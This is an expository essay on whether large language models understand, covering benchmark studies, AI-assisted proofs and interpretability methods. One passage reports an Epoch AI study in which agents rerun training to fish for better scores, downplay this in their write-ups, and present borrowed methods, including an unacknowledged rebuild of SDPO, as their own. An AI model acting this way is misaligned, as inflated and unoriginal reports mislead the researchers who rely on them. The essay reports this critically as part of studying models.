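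*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that the probabilities a model gives to strings of words correspond to its competence, and its answers to prompts correspond to its performance. To test a model's grammar, a researcher could ask it which of "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here" is correct, or skip the question and compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences.

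*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared both methods with a third, which reads linguistic information from the model's internal activity. Models did worst when they had to answer questions about language and best on the internal measure. Instruction tuning improved their answers but barely changed the internal measure. That fits the idea that later training often makes existing abilities easier to use. (The internal measure may overstate competence, though, because a model doesn't necessarily use all the information that researchers can find in its activity.)

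The distinction can also become an excuse, because if every failure might be due to some obstacle, no failure could count against competence. Anyone who blames an obstacle should therefore be able to remove it and get the right answers.

### Changing a familiar problem

A model that has memorised a problem should do badly on an altered version of it. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks, each with a familiar version and one with altered rules. In one task, models had to add in base 9 as well as in ordinary base 10. Base 9 has no digit above 8, so 36 + 25 is 62 instead of 61. In another, they had to predict the output of programs in a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 and the other models generally did better than chance on the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the familiar ones.

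If a model makes more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, some of its skill depends on familiar conditions. That doesn't prove the model only recites, because most people would make more mistakes in base 9 too.

*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made smaller changes, varying the names and numbers in 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Scores tended to fall and differed from one set of numbers to the next. For the strongest models, new numbers made little difference, so stored answers can't explain their results. Irrelevant remarks did more harm, cutting accuracy by as much as 65%. When the researchers added to a problem about picking kiwis that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, some models subtracted the five. These models seem to have learned how to solve such problems, but also to use every number they are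 given, a shortcut that usually works because school problems rarely contain a number the solver doesn't need.

Both papers tested models that are now several generations old. The closest comparison for current models is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that most people find easy. For one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The researchers wrote new questions, which makes contamination unlikely, and arranged them in families of four close variants.

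The best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. So even the best models sometimes fail when a question is changed slightly or repeated, but far less often than the weakest.

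Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower figure can therefore arise without any hidden defect, although it matters more to anyone who has to rely on every answer.

The top five models gave a right answer at least once in every family, so they seem to have the competence even though their performance is unreliable. But one right answer can be a lucky guess, especially when the answer is a small number. Visual perception was involved in 73% of all the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. These errors don't necessarily show a lack of understanding, because a model that misreads the neon sign may still understand what a third letter is.

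These figures don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately started each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Even a new exam question can be a bad test for a model. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by examining why exams work for people. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the common misunderstandings. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

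They make this precise as follows. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation $f$ labels each string as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct one. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions, $S$, such that

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

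A person who answers every question in the keystone set $S$ correctly has understood the concept. This inference can fail for a model, because its interpretation $f$ may lie outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, the set of ways people interpret the concept. A model has "Potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages, if it answers everything in $S$ correctly but its interpretation differs from the correct one, $f^*$.

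The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to apply the ones they had defined. For instance, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

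| Task, after a correct definition | Published failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers scaled the rate for the first task so that 1 means 50% wrong answers, the same as guessing.

They also asked each model to judge its own examples, to find out whether it had a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept or no consistent idea. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its examples about 32% of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini's did so less than 2% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, the rate was about 2%, yet 52% of its edits were wrong, so a model can be consistent and still misapply a concept.

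An automated version of the test had models write new questions on a subject, answer them and grade the answers. Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then marked this answer wrong.

The results are good evidence that a model's definition of a concept tells us little about whether it can use the concept. They are weaker evidence of a kind of misunderstanding that no person could have, for several reasons:

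- **People.** The researchers gave examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they had no comparison group of people doing the same tasks. Plenty of students can recite a definition that they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to allow for this by also requiring some correct classifications, which improved the models' later answers only modestly.
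- **Slips.** In the formal definition, an interpretation is fixed, so one wrong answer is enough to show that $f\neq f^*$. A person who understood haikus perfectly but once miscounted the syllables would fail this test too. The definition leaves no room for the difference between competence and performance.
- **Perception.** Token IDs don't convey sounds, which makes rhymes and syllables unusually hard for a network. This can't explain the mistakes in game theory.

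The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Researchers can also keep a puzzle's rules the same and make it longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) did this with four kinds of puzzle, comparing models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions, including two versions of DeepSeek. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, neither kind solved any.

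One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The general solution is short. To move $n$ disks, move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the others on top of it. But the list of moves has at least $2^n-1$ entries, and a single wrong move spoils it. Here is how often a solver that gets 99.9% of moves right would produce a perfect list:

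| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | less than 1 in 100 trillion |

A collapse in scores can therefore come from rare slips in a long answer. But slips don't fully explain the collapse, because the reasoning models also wrote out much less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, where one would expect them to need more.

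*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed the failures to the answer format. When asked for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, nearly always got it right in fewer than 5,000 tokens. The paper calls these tests preliminary. It also argues that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows almost automatically from the last, while a puzzle with far fewer moves can require a search through many options.

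The program shows that the models could express the method, but it may not show that they worked it out. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the training data almost certainly contained the program many times. The long list tests whether a model can carry out the procedure without making a mistake, and the program may test whether it remembers a textbook solution. Neither is a good test of whether it could solve an unfamiliar puzzle of the same kind.

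In another puzzle, River Crossing, the solver must get pairs of people across a river in a small boat, under a rule about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the original experiments included starting positions with no solution. For example, six pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. When the test included only solvable cases, models could handle more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, though, they still went wrong at about eight disks, even with help to work in stages.

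So the criticism invalidates the River Crossing result but only part of the Tower of Hanoi result. The remaining failures show that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure in text. That is a real limit that people share, although a person with a pencil and enough patience could finish the eight-disk puzzle.

### Problems without a known answer

Mathematics offers the hardest test for the view that models copy, because a model can't copy a solution that doesn't exist. However, it is hard to be sure that no solution existed before the model produced its own.

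In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the answers. This was useful, since Bloom had missed those papers, but it was retrieval from an outside source.

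The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is a different matter. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of one unit, nearly every point has four neighbours at that distance, which gives about $2n$ pairs. A spacing of a fifth of a unit works better. Each point then has 12 such neighbours, four of them five steps away along the grid lines and eight of them three steps one way and four the other. That gives about $6n$ pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, in the sense that for any $\varepsilon>0$ the number of pairs stays below

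$$n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

once $n$ is large enough. To refute this, one has to find arrangements that keep beating the limit for some fixed $\varepsilon$. An internal OpenAI model did so in May 2026, by which time, as De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the conjecture had been open for 80 years. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The published literature could supply methods and partial results, but no answer. Anyone who had expected a model to repeat the prevailing opinion would also have predicted the opposite result, since Erdős thought the conjecture was true.

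The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is older and much more famous. There are 455,052,511 prime numbers below 10 billion, and a standard formula comes within about 3,100 of the true count. The hypothesis amounts to saying that the formula's error for the primes up to $x$ never grows much faster than $\sqrt{x}$. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

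*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified the proof the next day, after checking that the formal statement matched the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved the stated theorem, and that it didn't exploit a bug in Lean itself. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed his own checks, which included a second, independently written checking program.

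These results rule out retrieval of an existing answer. A missing reference is plausible for one of the hundreds of problems on Bloom's list, but not for the most famous problem in mathematics. (A human mathematician did post a 940-page draft on the same day as Alpöge. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.)

### Search, recombination and guidance

Of the other explanations that remain, search assumes the least understanding. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, so a system could in principle try one proof after another until one passes. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, compares the result to the 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which he calls an amazing use of brute force.

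Blind search can't have been enough. A proof with just 100 steps and ten plausible options at each has $10^{100}$ possible versions, and this one is vastly longer. Something had to favour the promising steps. Deep Blue relied partly on chess knowledge that its programmers had built in. For the Riemann hypothesis, the guidance came from Alpöge and from whatever Claude had learned about mathematics. So to judge whether Claude understood anything, we would need to know how it chose what to try, not just how much it searched.

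Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives one example. An earlier argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov solves a related problem about functions. It uses multiplicity, roughly how many times over a function equals zero at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to get the same effect from a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$ for a sum of length $X$. Alpöge says this would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. His enthusiasm isn't neutral evidence, because he is describing his own project and his employer's product. Still, the suggestion looks like a judgement about how an idea from one field could work in another.

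Recombination is harder to separate from understanding. Torres reports that a number theorist said the proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Rubinstein has listed the published results it relies on. In that sense the proof recombines known results, as do most human proofs. In mathematics, much of "grasping connections" is seeing which results fit together and what has to change before they do. A critic who accepts that Claude recombined known results but denies that it understood them has to explain what more a mathematician does.

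Human guidance is the strongest reason not to give Claude all the credit. Marcus stresses that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, worked with the model for months. Alpöge says he directed the work toward combining two ideas from a simplified setting, and guided it to the right counterpart of that setting before Claude took the lead. He calls some of the ideas in the simplified setting new but doesn't say who had them. The proof therefore shows what Alpöge and Claude could do together, but we can't tell from the finished code what Claude would have done alone.

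But models don't always need guidance. In October 2026, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results. Most took a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of a Quanta Magazine report, so the person who typed it can't have supplied the proof. These problems were less famous, though, and the release included only successes, so it doesn't show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

Marcus also doubts that the achievement will carry over to other subjects. Claude and Alpöge used Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already translated into code. Biology and business have nothing similar. This is a good objection to treating the proof as evidence of understanding in general, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about mathematics.

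Some critics think human understanding is missing. De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to share a proof and gain insight from it, and that they can't do this with the AI proofs. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The critics are right that a computer's certificate explains nothing. But whether people understand a proof is a separate question from whether the system that found it understood it.

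The certificate doesn't settle the second question either, because Lean checks only the steps, not how anyone came up with them. It would be better to test whether the model can identify the essential steps, shorten the argument or adapt it to a related problem. Some of this work has begun. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, although it still assumes 13 hypotheses. He has also checked a version of the proof with only about 76,000 lines, which someone posted on 25 November.

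Philosophers distinguish several senses of understanding, and the proofs are better evidence for some than for others. If understanding means responding correctly, the proofs meet that standard on problems that no one else had managed to solve. They are also strong evidence that the model grasps connections within the areas of mathematics they cover. They add almost no evidence about whether the model's words refer to things in the world, and none about whether it has experiences.

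### A method that the models didn't find

The research group Epoch AI gave models a different kind of open problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had finished training too early for the SDPO paper to be in their training data. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

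On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. Adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Both models also presented borrowed methods as new. Anyone relying on the write-ups would have overestimated the results and the originality of the methods, so Owen and Bye had to check the experiments themselves.

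While the study was under way, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. The researchers could tell because the model had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Without a record of that search, the method would have looked like the model's own idea.

Other experiments are consistent with this. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also gave agents a research task without internet access. None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked best all resembled published ones.

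Models can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and yet fail to match one training technique, but the two tasks provide very different feedback. Lean definitively accepts or rejects every step of a proof, whereas a training run takes hours and returns a noisy score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar point about benchmarks, which mostly cover narrow tasks where a program can verify success.

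The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked well enough to publish, and nobody counted the human attempts that failed. Most people who understand how language models are trained have never invented a better way to train them, so the result is weak evidence that the models don't understand the subject. It is stronger evidence against the idea that success in mathematics will carry over to any kind of research.

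Ideas weren't the only obstacle, since Astra still fell short of the original results. Fable 5.1, which also seemed to remember the paper, started to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 could not match the published score even when researchers gave it the paper's text.

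## What a model's internals can show about understanding

Epoch AI could trace GPT-6 Astra's method to its source because it had a record of the model's searches. Most answers come without such a record, but researchers can still examine the network that produced them. Their findings need to be interpreted as carefully as the answers. Researchers who report finding a concept inside a model may have shown only that the model's activity carries information about that concept, or they may also have shown that the model uses this information to produce its answers.

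### Five grades of evidence

The table grades such findings from weakest to strongest. It applies the grades to the best-known feature in any language model, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, released in March 2024.

| Grade | What researchers have to show | Does the bridge feature reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe can tell from the model's activity whether a property is present | Yes |
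| Selective | The internal state responds to that property and little else | Only when strongly active |
| Steerable | Changing the state changes the output as predicted | Yes |
| In use | The model relies on the state in normal operation | Not shown |
| General | The account covers most of the behaviour and holds on new inputs | No |

A model that grasps a connection has to use what it represents. A claim that a model understands in this sense therefore needs evidence that the model uses the represented information. The claim is weak if researchers have shown only that they can read that information from the model's internal state.

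### How researchers found the bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, recorded Claude's activity halfway through its layers. They then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each vector $x$ from a small number of parts:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is active, and $b$ is a constant. The largest autoencoder had 34 million directions. Its training penalised both errors in the rebuilt vector and activity, so on average fewer than 300 directions were active on a token. The researchers did not specify in advance which properties the autoencoder should find. They named the features afterwards by looking at the text that activated each one most.

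### Readable: the information is there

When the bridge feature is strongly active, the text is nearly always about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in six languages, including Greek and Vietnamese, and this feature had the highest average activity in all six. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

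Probes can mislead because they can learn the task themselves. Suppose a model's activity records that a text contains the words "orange", "suspension" and "San Francisco", but the model never combines them to identify the Golden Gate Bridge. A powerful probe could learn that these words together usually refer to the bridge. It would detect the bridge reliably, and researchers would wrongly attribute the probe's inference to the model.

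One remedy, from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is to train the same kind of probe on words with random labels. If it learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones means little. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov instead used description length, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of information to predict the labels. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) recall this debate in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and say researchers never settled how powerful a probe should be.

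Researchers can also find a property represented inside a model that the model itself doesn't have. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude questions such as "What is it like to be you?", the active features included one for ghosts and souls and another for statements that machines lack consciousness. A model could use either feature to deny that it is conscious. The researchers warn that such features don't show that the model has the qualities they represent.

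### Selective: little else sets it off

A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might really be a feature for bridges, or for famous landmarks. To rule this out, researchers need to estimate two probabilities:

$$P(\text{bridge}\mid\text{feature active})\qquad\qquad P(\text{feature active}\mid\text{bridge})$$

Templeton and colleagues call the first specificity and the second sensitivity. To measure specificity, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 activations from 0 (the text has nothing to do with the bridge) to 3 (the feature picks out exactly the right text). The strong activations scored highly. Some of the weaker ones were on text about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

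*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post about the research, objects that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge, so its name gives a false sense of security. Both sides can be right. Suppose a feature is strongly active on 50 tokens, all about the bridge, and weakly active on another 950, only 100 of them about the bridge. The name fits every strong activation but only 15% of all activations. The researchers' defence that strong activations affect the output most is reasonable, but it means the name describes only part of the feature's range.

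The researchers have much less evidence about sensitivity. The Wikipedia sentences are a spot check, and they say they had trouble collecting an unbiased sample of text about a concept.

The bridge is also an unusually clear case. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), just under half of the directions seem interpretable, and that figure depends on Claude's own judgement. The paper uses the neutral word "feature" rather than "concept" because a direction may be interpretable without representing anything.

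### Steerable: changing it changes the output

Templeton and colleagues then fixed the bridge feature at ten times the highest value they had observed. Claude normally said it had no physical form when asked about it, but with the feature fixed at this value it wrote "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The researchers had named the feature from the texts that activated it, and the name correctly predicted its effect in a conversation about something else. A feature that was only correlated with the bridge would not have this effect.

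Many readable directions fail this test. The researchers made simple probes from a few examples by subtracting the model's activity on unrelated text from its activity on relevant text. They mostly couldn't steer the model with these probes, even where the autoencoder's features worked.

The experiment's weakness is that no ordinary text pushes the feature to ten times its maximum. A network could contain a component that stays at zero on all normal text but has a strong connection to the output. Forcing that component to a high value would change what the model writes, even though the component plays no part in any normal answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about such dormant pathways. Critics of one popular method argued that it could activate these pathways and so misdescribe how a model works. Its defenders replied that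 the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the model.

The steered answer is also false. A model that understood what the bridge is would not claim to be it, so the experiment shows that the feature influences what Claude writes about the bridge, but it doesn't show that Claude understands the bridge. Setting another feature, for hatred and slurs, to 20 times its maximum activation made Claude produce racist text. The researchers point out that this doesn't mean Claude would write such text in normal use.

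### In use: the model relies on it

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a feature by setting the feature to zero during an ordinary run and seeing what the model can no longer do. With the bridge feature set to zero, they could ask Claude for the name of the orange bridge in San Francisco. If Claude stopped answering correctly but could still name other bridges, that would show that it relies on the feature.

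Templeton and colleagues ran similar tests on other features. They gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it completes with "Sacramento", and switched off the active features one at a time. The five that mattered most were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. They then asked which team was the biggest rival of Bryant's team (the answer is the Boston Celtics). The features for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles hardly did. So Claude relied on the California feature mainly for the question that required it.

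A feature's activity was a poor indicator of its effect. The California feature was only the 97th most active on the first prompt, and just three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The researchers call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts their method found no interesting intermediate steps.

Switching off a component can hide its role or suggest one it doesn't have. If a second component does the same job, removing the first may change nothing, as happened with many of the neurons in Othello-GPT. Removing a component can also put the network into a state it never normally reaches and disrupt something unrelated. Researchers can reduce the second problem with an interchange intervention, which replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. The inserted activity then comes from a real run, though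 its combination with the rest of the network's activity may still be new.

### General: it covers the behaviour

Explaining how Claude answers questions about the Golden Gate Bridge takes more than finding one feature. Researchers would also need to know what activates the feature, what later layers do with it and which other components contribute. Nobody has such an account of Claude's answers about the bridge, though researchers do have one of Nanda's small network for modular addition and have checked it on every possible sum.

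The tools also leave a lot out. Templeton and colleagues report that their autoencoders captured at least 65% of the variation in Claude's activity at one layer. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They think they may have missed the vast majority of the model's features. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, particularly since a model can also represent one thing by combining several features. For example, it could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

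Replacement models, which Anthropic used to trace how a model got from "Dallas" to "Austin", also approximate the original network. The interpretability company Goodfire repeated the method and reported in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* that its best replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%, consistent with Anthropic's results. A replacement may give the same answer as the original but reach it differently, so researchers have to test their findings on the original too, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

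An explanation can also depend on the examples that researchers used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews evidence that rewording the prompts, without changing the task, can produce a substantially different circuit. Some explanations seem accurate on the original kind of input but fail on others. Researchers should therefore set aside new inputs for testing a circuit, as they do for testing a model.

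### One network, many explanations

Researchers usually assume that careful work will lead to one correct account of how a network does something. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for them to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed a function called XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it:

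| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network must answer 1 if exactly one of A and B is true, and 0 otherwise. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then answer 1 if only the first is true. Or it could compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then answer 1 if either is true. Both methods always give the right answer, but they use different intermediate steps.

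The researchers first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly when the rest was removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, and found an average of about 536 per circuit. One neuron can have several interpretations. For example, if a neuron adds the two inputs, its values in the four rows are 0, 1, 1 and 2. It is an "or" neuron if anything above 0.5 counts as "true", and an "and" neuron if the threshold is 1.5.

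Next they worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms and searching for places where the network might carry them out. Interchange interventions confirmed 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. But training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions.

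That last result gives some reason to expect less ambiguity in language models, which learn a huge variety of tasks. The toy networks also have only four possible inputs, so experiments have few chances to tell two explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues accept that these networks may be unrepresentative, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

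They also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is enough for many purposes, but whether it is enough for a claim about understanding depends on how the competing explanations differ. If Claude uses "California" to get to "Sacramento" in all of them, it hardly matters which neurons are involved. If Claude goes straight from "Kobe Bryant" to "Sacramento" in one of them, the explanations differ on whether Claude uses "California" at all, and the claim about understanding depends on that step.

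### Mappings that can match anything

A more general problem concerns causal abstraction, a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Researchers propose an algorithm and a map that connects its steps to the network's activity. They then change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network and check whether both give the same answer. If the answers always match, the algorithm counts as a description of what the network does.

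Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. It then answers with the other name. Here the giver is the second person. If researchers replace this step with its value from a sentence in which the first person does the giving, the algorithm answers "Kristi". A matching network should do the same after the corresponding swap:

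$$h_{\text{new}}=\phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}\,[\phi(h),\,\phi(h_{\text{other}})]\big)$$

$h$ is the network's activity on the first sentence, $h_{\text{other}}$ is its activity on the second, and $\phi$ is the map. The map rewrites the activity in new coordinates, a few of which represent the intermediate step. The swap replaces those few, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts the result back to the original coordinates. Researchers usually require $\phi$ to be linear, which in this study means it can only rotate or reflect the coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, so Sutter and colleagues also tried much more flexible maps.

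With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained Pythia models, which had random weights and couldn't do the task. A flexible map could also make the algorithm fit the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The map must have supplied the solution, as a powerful probe can.

The researchers also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if there are no limits on the map. The most important conditions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can still lead to every possible output. Roughly, a flexible enough map can then compute from the network's activity what the algorithm would do, and produce new activity that leads to that answer.

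Defenders of the method have two good replies:

- **Restrict the map.** Linear maps can't do so much of the work. In the experiments, their success followed the model's own progress on the task much more closely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation of such a step. (Some features need several dimensions, as the circles for numbers do, but a linear map can still find them.)
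- **Demand predictions on new cases.** The theorem says that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names it hadn't met in training, it failed.

Neither reply fully solves the problem. Sutter and colleagues find the case for linear maps intuitive but can't justify it formally, and their linear maps sometimes did better than the model. Their flexible maps also worked on new sentences when the names were familiar, so the new cases have to differ enough from those used to fit the map. The result defeats the argument that a model must use an algorithm because someone found a map that fits. It is a much weaker objection to findings that rest on simple maps and successful predictions, such as the linear probes and interventions on Othello-GPT.

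### The same picture from different networks

Even a complete record of a network's outputs may not show how the network is organised internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and gives its colour, so the picture is a complete record of its outputs. Researchers can also plot a single neuron's activity at every pixel as a picture, which lets them see how the network builds up the image.

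One network came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed target. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's finished picture of a skull. Both networks output the same picture, but the pictures formed by their individual neurons were very different.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured if the network handles one idea with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be separate interfere with each other. In an image generator, for instance, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The evolved network came closer to having one mechanism for each idea, with little interference between them. When the researchers varied the weights,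 networks of this kind were much better at changing one underlying idea in a picture.

The difference could affect what a network learns next, though it can't affect the skull itself. If a model has separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, learning a better method in one won't help in the other. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have this problem, especially on subjects with little training data.

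Their evidence for that is an analogy, as they acknowledge. Language models learn from trillions of tokens on many subjects, not from one picture, and the researchers don't claim that gradient descent always produces this kind of disorder. Studies of arithmetic in real models have mixed results. The neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for both sums and dates look like a unified mechanism, while the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found look more fractured.

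Networks trained in the same way can still differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small networks that track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 are always right, but the smallest group of units that reliably carries this information has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Here the networks themselves differ, whereas in the XOR problem one network has many explanations. A circuit found in one model may therefore be absent from another that gives the same answers.

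### What interpretability teams say in 2026

The leading teams make modest claims about their methods. Templeton and colleagues said in 2024 that they had no rigorous way to test whether their features faithfully capture what a model computes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat its results like preliminary ideas that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. One result is that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether the feature will steer the model. If that holds, knowing which texts activate a feature isn't enough to predict what it does.

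In May 2026 Anthropic also introduced a method that uses a language model to describe a model's activity in ordinary sentences. These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features. But a fluent description can be wrong, as can a model's own account of how it added two numbers, and by itself it is evidence only that a property can be read from the activity.

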